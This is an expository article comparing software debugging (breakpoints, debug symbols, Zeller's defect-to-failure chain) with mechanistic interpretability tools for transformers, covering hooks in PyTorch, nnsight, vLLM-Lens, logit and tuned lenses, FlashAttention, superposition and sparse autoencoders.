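# What software debugging tools teach about inspecting neural networks

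## What a debugger does and what happens in a forward pass

A debugger is a tool for controlling a program as it runs, usually to find out why the program does something wrong. A programmer can use it to pause the program at a chosen line, inspect the values in memory, change them, and let the program continue.

An artificial neural network also runs on a computer, but nobody wrote its rules line by line. It is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called parameters or weights, come from training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field of mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model through its internal computations, in contrast to work that looks only at inputs and outputs. Many of the field's tools resemble a debugger's. How closely they do depends on what a fault in a program is and on what a network computes between input and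 output.

### From defect to failure

In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller (2003) distinguishes several things that programmers call a "bug". A *defect* is an error in the code. When the program executes the defect under the right circumstances, it causes an *infection*, which is an error in the program's state (the values in its memory). The infection can spread to other values as the program runs. If it reaches something a user can observe, the result is a *failure*.

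A small C program called `sample` shows the chain. Its full code is in Zeller's slides, *How Failures Come to be*. The program should sort the numbers that a user types after its name. `sample 9 8 7` correctly prints 7 8 9, but `sample 11 14` prints 0 11.

The program copies the numbers into an array `a`, calls a sorting routine and prints the array. It passes the routine `argc`, a count that C supplies, as the number of values to sort. But `argc` also counts the program's own name, so it is 3 when the user types two numbers. The defect is that the line passes `argc` instead of `argc - 1`. With a size of 3, the routine treats the memory cell just after the array as a third number. In the failing run this cell happens to hold 0. Sorting 11, 14 and 0 moves the 0 to the front, so the program prints the first two cells as 0 and 11.

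The run with 9, 8 and 7 executes the same defect. The routine sorts four cells instead of three, and the output is correct only because the stray cell holds a number large enough to stay at the end. The state is infected, but no failure follows. This is why testing can show that defects are present but never that they are absent, a point Zeller recalls from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. However, every failure can be traced back to an infection, and every infection to a defect. Most of debugging consists of this tracing.

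Finding the cause of a crash is difficult because there is so much program state to search. Zeller's snapshot of the GNU C compiler at one moment contains 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them, one of which makes the compiler crash. A whole run passes through millions or billions of such states.

### Four ways of reasoning about a program

Zeller sorts the techniques for this search by the kind of reasoning they use and adds in *Program Analysis* that each kind needs a different number of runs.

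In deduction, the programmer or a tool reads the code, without running it, to work out what can and cannot happen. In `sample`, the 0 on the screen is the value of `a[0]`, and only the sorting routine and the lines that fill the array can write to `a[0]`, so nothing else needs to be searched. Deduction can find errors, such as reading a variable before it has a value, but it cannot show that an error caused this failure, because it doesn't examine the run that failed.

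Observation finds facts from a single run. In an example Zeller retells in *Scientific Debugging*, a programmer suspects the sorting routine and predicts that at its first line the array will hold 11 and 14 and the size will be 2. The debugger shows that the array holds 11, 14 and 0 and the size is 3. The program state is already wrong before sorting begins, so the sorting routine did not cause the error.

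Induction summarises many runs and finds anomalies, the ways in which failing runs differ from working ones. A correctly identified anomaly can still explain very little. Zeller imagines a program that prints "a = 0" although `a` is not zero. A tool that searches many runs for conditions common to all the failures might report that `a` is always either odd or smaller than 2,054,567. The actual cause is that the programmer used a formatting code for whole numbers to print a floating-point number.

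To find the cause of a failure, the programmer has to experiment by changing something, running the program again and checking whether the failure goes away. In `sample`, the programmer halts at the start of the sorting routine, changes the size from 3 to 2 by hand and resumes. The program then outputs 11 14. Changing `argc` to `argc - 1` in the code has the same effect.

This relies on defining a cause as an event that precedes the effect and without which the effect would not have occurred. Taken literally, that definition is too broad, because it makes electricity a cause of the failure in `sample`. Zeller therefore defines the actual cause as a minimal difference between the run that fails and the closest possible run that does not. To prove a cause, the experimenter needs both runs and must be able to repeat them exactly. A cause also need not be an error. A virus that arrives by e-mail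 causes an infection, but an e-mail may legitimately contain anything, and deciding what counts as an error requires a specification of correct behaviour.

Programmers can rerun a program with one value changed, and anyone who holds a neural network's weights can likewise repeat a run with a single number changed. Which numbers they can change depends on the steps of the run.

### The forward pass of a transformer

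A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, with the weights fixed. Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. One large example is Kimi K3, which Kimi (2026) announced as the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its model card lists 93 layers, a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers.

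The pass begins with text, which software cuts into *tokens*, words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network looks up a vector for each token, its *embedding*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls each token's vector, as the layers update it, the *residual stream*. Each layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding a result. The numbers the network computes along the way are its *activations*.

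A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does the following:

1. It computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at every position.
2. For the token at hand, it compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector from the same position and each earlier one, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
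3. It takes the weighted average of the value vectors, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the product to the token's residual stream.

In this way the vector at the word "it" can pick up information about a noun ten words earlier. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position alone. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) draws the same contrast. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple non-linear function to each number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix brings the list back to the original length. The entries of the long list are the MLP's *neurons*.

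Since both parts only ever add to the stream, its content after the last layer is a sum. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with $h_0$ for the embeddings and $L$ for the number of layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right), \qquad h'_k = h_{k-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}).$$

The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which for any given input amounts roughly to rescaling the vectors.

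At the end of the forward pass, the network multiplies the last token's vector by the unembedding matrix to get the *logits*, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for models such as GPT-2. Software outside the network picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts the next forward pass, so a 500-token answer ordinarily takes about 500 passes.

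The sum is useful because the unembedding is also a matrix multiplication, so each term contributes separately to the logits, apart from rescaling. Elhage and colleagues show this for the term $h_0$, which goes from the embedding to the output without passing through any layer. It can carry only information about which token tends to follow which, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything that depends on earlier words must come from the other terms. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the stream to memory, since what a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding the negative. They saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

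Some recent models depart from the plain sum. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer with "hyper-connections", which, as *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) explains, replace the single stream by several parallel ones that the network mixes in proportions that depend on the input. Kimi K3 has Attention Residuals instead. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), the input to layer $l$ is then

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i,$$

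where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and the weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ add up to 1 and depend partly on those outputs. In the ordinary transformer every earlier output counts equally. The change matters for inspection, since most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over naturally to several, as *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out.

### Memory without variables

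Olah, a co-author of the 2021 framework, has taken the comparison between programs and networks furthest, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022). Olah likens a trained network to a program binary, the machine instructions that a computer executes, and the researcher to a reverse engineer who must work out what the binary does.

| Computer program | Neural network |
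|---|---|
| The binary | The parameters, or weights |
| The processor or virtual machine that runs the binary | The architecture |
| The contents of memory at one moment of the run | The activations of one layer |
| A variable, kept at some place in memory | A neuron, or a direction that stands for a feature |
| Reverse engineering of the binary | Mechanistic interpretability |

Olah uses the table to argue that researchers must divide a network's activations into pieces they can understand independently, and calls this arguably the central task of the field. Nobody can learn what a large program does by trying all its inputs, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Reverse engineers can still understand the program, because its code is a finite description of its behaviour on every input. A network's weights are also a finite description of its behaviour.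 But a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects a later one, so a reader must know what those activations represent to understand it, just as a reader of `y = x + 5` must know what `x` and `y` stand for. The activations form a vector with thousands of entries, and the space of possible vectors is far too large to explore point by point. Programmers face the same problem with computer memory, and they solve it by dividing the memory into variables that they can understand one at a time.

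This is a good argument about what such an understanding would need, but Olah assumes for the sake of discussion that networks have parts of the right kind. Transformers without MLPs are an exception, because researchers can describe every operation in them in terms of the input tokens and output logits, with no variables in between. The exception doesn't cover ordinary language models, which have MLPs.

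The most encouraging cases come from vision models. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars. Its weights connect it to a neuron for windows in the upper part of the image and a neuron for wheels in the lower part. The weights are just a grid of numbers to someone who doesn't know what the three neurons respond to, but someone who does can read them like a line of code that defines a car.

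The counterpart of a variable's meaning is a *feature*, a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition. Olah does not count every function of the input as a feature, because an arbitrary mixture of cars and cats would then qualify. He prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts when a concept is present and also causally affects what the model does with that concept. In Zeller's terms, observation or induction can show that the structure predicts the concept, but showing the causal effect requires an experiment.

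The simplest such structure is a direction. If part of a network outputs two activations, each output is a point in a plane, and a *feature direction* is an arrow in that plane. If the arrow for "French" is (0.6, 0.8), the strength of the feature is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second. The outputs (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both give a strength of 5, although both activations differ, so a person who looked at only one activation could not tell how strong the feature was. In a real model, the arrow may have thousands of components.

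This kind of representation, in which a feature is a pattern over many activations and has no activation of its own, is called a *distributed representation*. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. Olah uses the term more loosely, for any representation that gives independent properties different directions, even if each direction coincides with a single neuron. The narrower sense matters more to someone using a debugger, because it means that no single memory location holds the feature's value. The directions may also overlap, because a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

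A programmer using a debugger can usually see the source code, with variable names that someone chose. A neural network has no source code or named variables. As Olah says in the talk, programmers turn a goal into source code and source code into a binary, whereas training goes directly from the goal to the parameters. Someone reverse engineering a network therefore has no original source code to recover.

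A forward pass usually has no branching either. A program takes different paths depending on its data, while a standard transformer performs the same sequence of matrix operations on every text. The nearest thing to an `if` statement is the routing in "mixture of experts" models, which replace an MLP with many smaller ones and run only a few of them for each token. Kimi K3, for example, runs 16 out of 896.

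## Breakpoints: pausing a forward pass to read or change it

A breakpoint marks where a debugger should pause a program. The programmer who changed the size from 3 to 2 in `sample` needed one at the start of the sorting routine. Researchers pause a neural network with a *hook*, a function that the framework calls after a chosen part of the network runs, and that can read or replace that part's output.

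### How a software breakpoint works

A program in memory is a row of bytes that encode instructions, and a debugger sets a breakpoint by overwriting one of them. *How debuggers work* (2011) demonstrates this on Linux with a small program that prints "Hello," and then "world!". To stop it between the two, the debugger does the following:

1. It notes the first byte of the instruction that comes after the first printout, which is `ba` in hexadecimal, and writes `cc` in its place. This is a *trap*, an instruction that makes the processor interrupt the program and hand control to the operating system.
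2. It lets the program run. "Hello," appears, the processor reaches the trap, and the operating system halts the program and notifies the debugger.
3. It puts `ba` back. It also moves the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, back by one byte, because the processor has already gone past the trap.
4. It lets the programmer read and change the program's memory.
5. It resumes the program, and "world!" appears.

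The trap is one byte long because the shortest instructions on these processors are one byte long. A longer trap could overwrite the start of the next instruction, and the program might jump straight to that instruction without passing the breakpoint.

Step 3 removes the breakpoint. To keep it, the debugger has the processor execute only the original instruction and then stop, which is called single-stepping. The debugger then writes the trap back and resumes the run. *Diverting trains of thought, wasting precious time* (2016) warns that this is unsafe if other threads (parallel strands of the same program) keep running, because they can pass the breakpoint without stopping while the trap is missing. Programmers also use stepping to watch a program advance one instruction or one line at a time.

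A breakpoint inside a loop stops the program on every iteration. Because a loop may have a million iterations, debuggers offer hit counts (stop only at the thousandth arrival) and conditions (stop only if `size > 2`). The trap still triggers each time, but the debugger checks the count or condition and immediately resumes the program if it isn't met.

### The same steps in PyTorch

Most interpretability researchers run networks in PyTorch, a Python library. A PyTorch model consists of modules, one for each layer, with smaller modules for attention and the MLP inside. The following code reads the vector of token 7 after layer 20, counting both from 0, and replaces it with another vector of the same length:

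```python
saved = {}

def hook(module, args, output):           # output[text, token, entry]
    saved["old"] = output[0, 7].clone()   # read
    output = output.clone()
    output[0, 7] = replacement            # overwrite
    return output

handle = model.model.layers[20].register_forward_hook(hook)
logits = model(**inputs).logits           # the forward pass
handle.remove()
```

PyTorch keeps a list of hooks for each module, so registering one does not overwrite any code. After layer 20 computes its output, PyTorch calls the functions on that layer's list and runs the next layer only once they have returned. If a function returns a *tensor*, PyTorch's word for a block of numbers, that tensor replaces the output. If it returns nothing, the output stays the same. The last line deletes the breakpoint.

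The pause is therefore an ordinary function call, and the programmer normally writes the code for it in advance. To inspect the layer's output interactively, the programmer can put Python's `breakpoint()` command inside the function, which opens a debugger there. Putting a hook on every layer amounts to stepping through the network one layer at a time.

Hit counts matter when the model generates text, because layer 20 then runs once for every new token. The first pass covers the whole prompt, but later passes usually cover only the newest token, since the software keeps the keys and values of the earlier ones. If the hook above stayed in place, `output[0, 7]` would work in the first pass and cause an error in the second.

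Even a small overwrite can have a visible effect. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B the text "The truth is the" and set three layer-16 MLP neurons to 10 at the last token. This inverted the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie". The result shows that these neurons can change the answer, but values set by hand may create a state that no real text would produce.

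### From tfdbg to nnsight

In 2016 it was harder to pause a network. With TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, programmers first described the whole computation as a graph of operations and then ran it with one call, which returned only the final result. Python's debugger could not show what happened inside that call. A debugger for the underlying C++ code could, but it did not relate what it showed to the graph. *TensorFlow Debugger*, by Cai, Breck and colleagues, describes a tool called tfdbg that could pause at a node of the graph, let the user override the node's value and continue. It could also stop when a number met a condition, such as being infinite, which is much easier to specify than a condition on the value of a feature. A typical use was to find which of thousands of operations first produced an infinite value during training. This is traditional debugging, since the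 fault usually lies in arithmetic that a programmer wrote.

PyTorch normally executes each operation as soon as Python reaches it, so hooks are enough to read or change a forward pass partway through. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability research, makes hooks easier to use. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, it inserts modules that only pass on their input, and gives each a name such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_z`. A researcher can use this name to set the output of one attention head to zero and see what the model does without it. The library also has a command that runs the model once and keeps every named activation. TransformerLens can remove hooks automatically after a run, which is important because a forgotten hook can go on changing results unnoticed, whereas a programmer notices a forgotten breakpoint when it stops the next run.

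Until recently, TransformerLens had its own implementation of the transformer, and its developers had to adapt every new kind of model to fit it. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that this took a lot of work and that any divergence from the original model could introduce bugs. Version 3.0 instead attaches hooks to the original code from Hugging Face, whose Transformers library is the usual way to load open models. The new version supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

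All of this assumes that the researcher can run the model, and large models need more hardware than many research groups have. In their survey of 184 interpretability papers, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that 60.6% of those since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields 25%. Their response was nnsight, a library that separates the experiment from the computer that runs the model. In nnsight, the edit from above looks like this:

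```python
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    old = model.model.layers[20].output[0, 7].clone().save()
    model.model.layers[20].output[0, 7] = replacement
```

Python does not execute the indented lines when it reaches them. In the 2024 version, NDIF's *nnsight* turned them into a graph of operations and merged it with the model's own graph. Its documentation describes a newer mechanism that is closer to a breakpoint. The researcher's code runs in its own thread, and when it requests the output of layer 20, it waits until the model has computed it. The code then receives the actual tensor and can change it before the model continues. It must request layers in the order in which they run. If it requests layer 5 and then layer 2, nnsight reports an error because layer 2 has already finished. The code can also act at a single step of text generation, which corresponds to a breakpoint's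 hit count.

With `remote=True`, nnsight sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and lets many researchers share them. This saves the time needed to load a model, which grows with its size, but adds a roughly constant communication delay. In the 2024 measurements, remote runs were faster for models with 3 billion parameters or more. However, the researcher can't inspect the run interactively while it is paused. Only values marked with `save()` come back, so a researcher who later needs another value has to run the experiment again.

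### Pausing a pass that many requests share

Some studies need thousands of long answers from a model, so speed matters. Inference engines such as vLLM, which companies use to serve models to many users, are much faster than the plain Hugging Face code, partly because they process many requests in the same forward pass. vLLM-Lens, a plugin that Alan Cooney developed and the UK government published in 2026, reads and changes activations inside vLLM.

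Sharing a pass creates a problem similar to threads slipping past a breakpoint. A hook on layer 20 receives the tokens of all current requests in one table. Suppose request A occupies rows 0 to 5, request B row 6 and request C rows 7 to 10. A researcher may want to *steer* only B, which means adding a vector to its residual stream to change the model's behaviour. If the hook changed the whole table, it would steer A and C as well. vLLM keeps a list of where each request begins and ends, here 0, 6, 7 and 11, and another that links these positions to request names. vLLM-Lens uses both lists to apply each operation only to the rows of the request that specified it.

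For large models, vLLM splits the work of each layer across several GPUs, which then add up their partial results so that each has the same residual stream. vLLM-Lens can therefore read the stream from one GPU, but it must make any change on all of them.

To measure speed, the developers used OPT-30B to answer 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and saved one layer's residual stream for every token. For libraries that do not set the batch size automatically, they started with 512 texts at a time and halved the number until the run fitted into memory. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times faster than nnsight 0.6.3 running on vLLM, and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It was about 20% slower than vLLM without extraction.

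These differences probably come more from the engines than from the hooks. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching, which copies activations from one forward pass into another, on Llama 3.1 8B with a batch of 32 texts. TransformerLens, nnsight and two other libraries all took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds. The comparison also favours vLLM-Lens somewhat, because its developers tuned it on the cluster they used for the test. In a provisional test, an improved version of nnsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one GPU and 1.9 times slower on four. NDIF later released nnsight 0.8.4 in November 2026, so the factor of 10.6 is probably out of date.

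More importantly, such experiments are now practical on very large models. The developers ran three lie detectors on 371 samples of a role-playing dataset. The detectors were *probes*, small classifiers trained to read one property from activations. Running them took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 GPUs with Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, and about 2 minutes on two GPUs with Gemma 3 27B, which is less than a thirtieth of the size. Researchers give up some flexibility in return, because vLLM-Lens works only on the residual stream, and other hooks require changes to its source code.

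No tool can simply save everything a model computes, as a debugger can when it writes a program's memory to disk. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that the residual stream vectors from just four layers of Qwen3-8B take up 268 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. vLLM's built-in extraction feature, which the same article describes, writes these vectors to files and covers only the prompt. Collecting activations for many tokens also takes time. The interpretability company Goodfire wanted them for 3 billion tokens from a very large model, which would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes how the company modified SGLang, another inference engine, to reach tens of thousands of tokens per second.

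### Reading a half-finished state

Suppose the run has stopped after layer 20 and the researcher has a vector of several thousand numbers. The simplest way to make sense of it is the *logit lens*, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It treats the vector as if the network ended there. With $h_l$ for the residual stream after layer $l$ and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the lens computes

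$$\mathrm{logits}_l = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l),$$

where norm is the network's final normalisation step. In nnsight this takes one line. NDIF's example uses the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and gets "Paris", but it reads GPT-2's last layer, where the lens can only repeat the model's own prediction. With the number of an earlier layer, the same line shows the prediction in the making. The method also works on models that are spread over several GPUs, for which Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, present an implementation.

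The logit lens works as well as it does because every layer adds to the same stream and the last step is a matrix multiplication. In GPT-2, the top-ranked token often looks like nonsense in the early layers, becomes a plausible guess in the middle and matches the final answer some layers before the end. These changes can look like the model revising its answer.

However, the state in the middle of a computation may not make sense on its own. A routine that sorts 14 and 11 may save the 11 elsewhere, copy the 14 one cell to the right and then write the 11 into the first cell. If the debugger stops it just before the last step, the array contains 14 twice. The programmer knows from reading the code that this is not a bug. A researcher who sees "Rome" ranked first at layer 20 and "Paris" at layer 30 has no such code to consult. The network may have been about to answer "Rome", or the vector may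 contain something that later layers use for another purpose and that the unembedding matrix happens to map to "Rome". Later layers can also cancel that part of the vector.

The *tuned lens*, which Nora Belrose and colleagues proposed in 2023, corrects for one source of error, namely that earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions from the last. It first translates the vector with a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$ for each layer:

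$$\mathrm{logits}_l = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones, while the model stays unchanged. This helps most with models such as BLOOM, for which the logit lens often just returns the current input token in many layers. But training also introduces a new ambiguity, because a translation that learns to predict the final answer may use information in $h_l$ that the later layers do not use.

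Both lenses can express the vector only as a prediction of the next token. If the network has stored the fact that a text is in French for use twenty words later, the lenses may not show it. Using a lens also doesn't change the computation, so researchers still need an experiment to show that later layers use what it displays.

### A location that every input reaches

When an ordinary program reaches a breakpoint, the programmer learns something just from where it stopped. If it stopped in the branch that handles negative numbers, it has encountered a negative number. A standard transformer has no branches, so a hook on layer 20 runs whether the model is translating a poem or inventing a court case, and a researcher can't tell which from the fact that the hook ran. Nor can the researcher catch refusals by choosing where to put the breakpoint, because refusals and other answers pass through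 the same places. The breakpoint would need a condition on the value of a feature, and to write that condition the researcher must first know how the network represents the feature.

Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception. In Kimi K3, a hook on one expert runs only for the tokens that expert receives, which would be one token in 56 if the model used all its experts equally. A hit shows that the router, the part of the network that scores the experts, gave this one a high enough score, but not why. The reason is harder to read than the condition of an `if` statement because the router compares scores from learned weights. Fast implementations also often compute all the chosen experts in one operation, which leaves no separate module to hook.

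### Values that the GPU never stores

Sometimes a researcher knows where a value is computed but cannot read it, because the GPU does not save it. If a GPU performs each operation separately, it must write every intermediate result to its main memory and read it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. Engineers therefore *fuse* several operations into one *kernel*, a GPU program that keeps intermediate results in a small, fast memory and then discards them.

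The most important loss is the attention weights, which specify how much a token takes from each earlier one. A text of 8,000 tokens has 64 million pairs of tokens, and every attention head in every layer has its own weights for them. Kernels such as FlashAttention avoid storing them. If $s_j$ is the score that results from comparing the current token's query with the key of token $j$, and $v_j$ is that token's value vector, the head needs

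$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The kernel processes the tokens in blocks, keeps running totals for the numerator and denominator of the fraction, and divides at the end. It rescales the totals along the way so that they don't become too large. The attention weight of token $j$ is $e^{s_j}$ divided by the complete denominator. By the time the denominator is complete, the kernel has already discarded the scores of the earlier blocks, so the full set of weights never exists in memory.

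Hooks can capture only values that exist during the forward pass, and adding more hooks does not change this. DMI, a tool that records internal values in Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, makes about 438 captures per forward pass in Qwen3-4B, compared with 37 vectors per token for vLLM's own extraction feature. But the DMI paper, *Beyond Hidden States*, notes that neither DMI nor vLLM's feature can capture attention weights unless the user replaces the kernel.

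One way out is to compute something from the queries and keys, which remain available. For a single token, that is cheap. For a whole text, vLLM (2026) presents a plugin called glassbox that summarises the table of scores without building it. If the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys of all $L$ tokens, the table is $S = QK^\top$, and its product with any vector $v$ is

$$Sv = Q(K^\top v).$$

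The right-hand side needs two multiplications with tall, narrow matrices instead of one with an $L \times L$ table. From these products, glassbox estimates the largest singular values of $S$, which measure how strongly a single pattern dominates the table. In a test of the small model OPT-125m on one prompt, the ratio of the two largest values stayed between 12 and 15 in layer 1 while the model generated text, but fell from 12.2 to 5.3 in layer 3. vLLM suggests that the head in layer 1 follows position and ignores content. That is plausible, but the ratio cannot show which words the head attended to, and the test did not examine whether such numbers predict errors.

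Hooks can also fail when an engine replays a *CUDA graph*, a sequence of GPU operations that it recorded once and reuses in later passes to save time. The replay skips Python code, including normal hooks. vLLM's example command for glassbox turns CUDA graphs off, whereas DMI builds its hooks to work within them.

Programmers had the same problem long before neural networks. An optimising compiler, which translates source code into faster machine code, may remove a variable, keep it only briefly in the processor or move an assignment to a later point. A debugger that stops at a line may then find no value, or a value that differs from what the source code implies. In 1982, John Hennessy developed algorithms that detect which variables no longer match the source and, where possible, reconstruct their proper values. Recomputing attention weights from queries and keys is the same kind of reconstruction.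 TensorFlow similarly rewrote its graph to make it faster before running it, so Cai and colleagues had tfdbg display the rewritten graph.

A changed value is easier to overlook than a missing one. Before version 3.0, TransformerLens by default merged some normalisation weights into neighbouring matrices and shifted other weights so that their average was zero. In the models they were designed for, these changes alter the intermediate activations but leave the predictions the same apart from rounding. Two researchers could therefore read different values at the same location in nominally the same model. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old behaviour.

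A programmer can usually recompile the program without optimisation, and a researcher can switch to a slower kernel that stores the attention weights. The slower kernel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. This hardly matters in most models, but in a mixture-of-experts model a tiny difference can lead the router to pick a different expert, as TransformerLens' *Special Cases* warns, and the errors then grow. The run that the researcher inspects may therefore use different experts from the run that failed.

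## Reading a variable when its meaning is spread over many numbers

A programmer who halts `sample` at the start of the sorting routine can type `print size`, and the debugger displays 3. The machine code contains no variable called `size`, only addresses and bytes. The debugger finds the value with *debug symbols*, a table that the compiler writes alongside the machine code when the programmer asks for it. The entry for `size` contains:

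- its name, `size`
- its type, `int`, which means a whole number stored in four bytes
- its location, for example 20 bytes below the start of the stack frame, the block of memory that belongs to one call of the routine

The debugger checks which routine the program has stopped in, because another routine may have its own `size`. It then works out the variable's address, reads the bytes `03 00 00 00` and uses the type to decode them. It needs the type as well as the address because the bytes `00 00 80 3f` mean 1.0 as a floating-point number but 1,065,353,216 as a whole number.

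PyTorch supplies a small part of a symbol table for a neural network. The name `model.model.layers[20]` leads to a block of numbers, each of which PyTorch can decode. But the table has no entry for "this text is French". To add one, a researcher needs a direction in activation space, the layers where it is valid, and evidence of what it represents. How hard this is depends on whether the features overlap as well as being spread over many numbers.

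### Features at right angles

Suppose that "French" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), as before, and "poem" has the direction (−0.8, 0.6), at a right angle to it. If the network outputs 1.4 and 5.2, multiplying by a matrix with the two directions as its rows gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.8\\ -0.8 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.4\\ 5.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5\\ 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

"French" has strength 5 and "poem" has strength 2. The matrix is a rotation, so it loses no information and neither feature affects the reading of the other.

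The researcher still has to find the right rotation, and the architecture of the residual stream doesn't determine which one that is. A researcher could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it without changing the network's outputs, provided the normalisation step treats all directions alike. But the non-linear function in an MLP acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons would change the result. This gives researchers some reason to expect that single neurons mean something.

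A rotation also gives only as many readings as there are activations. Kimi K3's residual stream has 7,168 numbers, so it can have at most 7,168 directions at right angles to each other. The model can probably distinguish far more people, places, words and grammatical patterns than that.

### Five features in two dimensions

A simple example of superposition has five features in a plane, where only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Each feature is an arrow of length 1, 72 degrees from its neighbours. To read a feature, the researcher takes the dot product of the activation vector with the feature's arrow. A feature with strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading, 0.31 (the cosine of 72°) to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 (the cosine of 144°) to the other two.

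| Features that are on | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With features 2 and 5 on, feature 1 has the highest reading although it is off. With features 1 and 3 on, feature 1 reads only 0.19. The arrows for features 2 and 5 add up to 0.62 times the arrow for feature 1, so "2 and 5 are on" and "1 is on at strength 0.62" are the same vector, and a better formula could not tell them apart.

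Such an arrangement can still work well if the network's features are *sparse*, meaning that each is off most of the time. If each feature is on in 1% of cases, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only about one case in 1,000. When a single feature is on at full strength, no other reading exceeds 0.31, so a neuron that subtracts 0.31 and replaces negative results with zero removes all the false readings. If the network stored two features at right angles and dropped the other three, it would miss an active feature in 3% of cases. If each feature were on half the time, two or more would be on together in 81% of cases, and the pentagon would be useless.

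In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five features and arranged their directions in a pentagon.

Random directions overlap less in larger networks. Two of them in 7,168 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.012. But these small overlaps add up, and 1,000 random features active at once would disturb a reading by about 0.37, so superposition depends on sparsity in large networks too. Someone debugging can rely less on that sparsity, because a failed run is not a random sample and may have failed precisely because features that seldom occur together did.

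### Sparse autoencoders: learning the table from data

If features rarely coincide, a plot of many activation vectors from the five-feature network shows five spokes, so the directions can be found without knowing in advance what they mean. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, does this in thousands of dimensions. It is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

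$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of dictionary entry $i$, with length 1, and $f_i$ is its strength. The vector $e_i$ and the numbers $b_i$ determine how the SAE calculates the strengths, and $c$ is a constant offset. Training leaves the language model alone and minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

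over a large number of activation vectors. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries or large strengths. A larger $\lambda$ makes the description sparser but less accurate. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ strongest entries.

In the five-feature example, an SAE that has learned the right directions can reconstruct the vector (0.62, 0) with features 2 and 5, at a penalty of $2\lambda$, or with feature 1, at a penalty of $0.62\lambda$. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the objective favours feature 1. This is usually correct, but if features 2 and 5 were actually on, the SAE is wrong and its output doesn't show the error.

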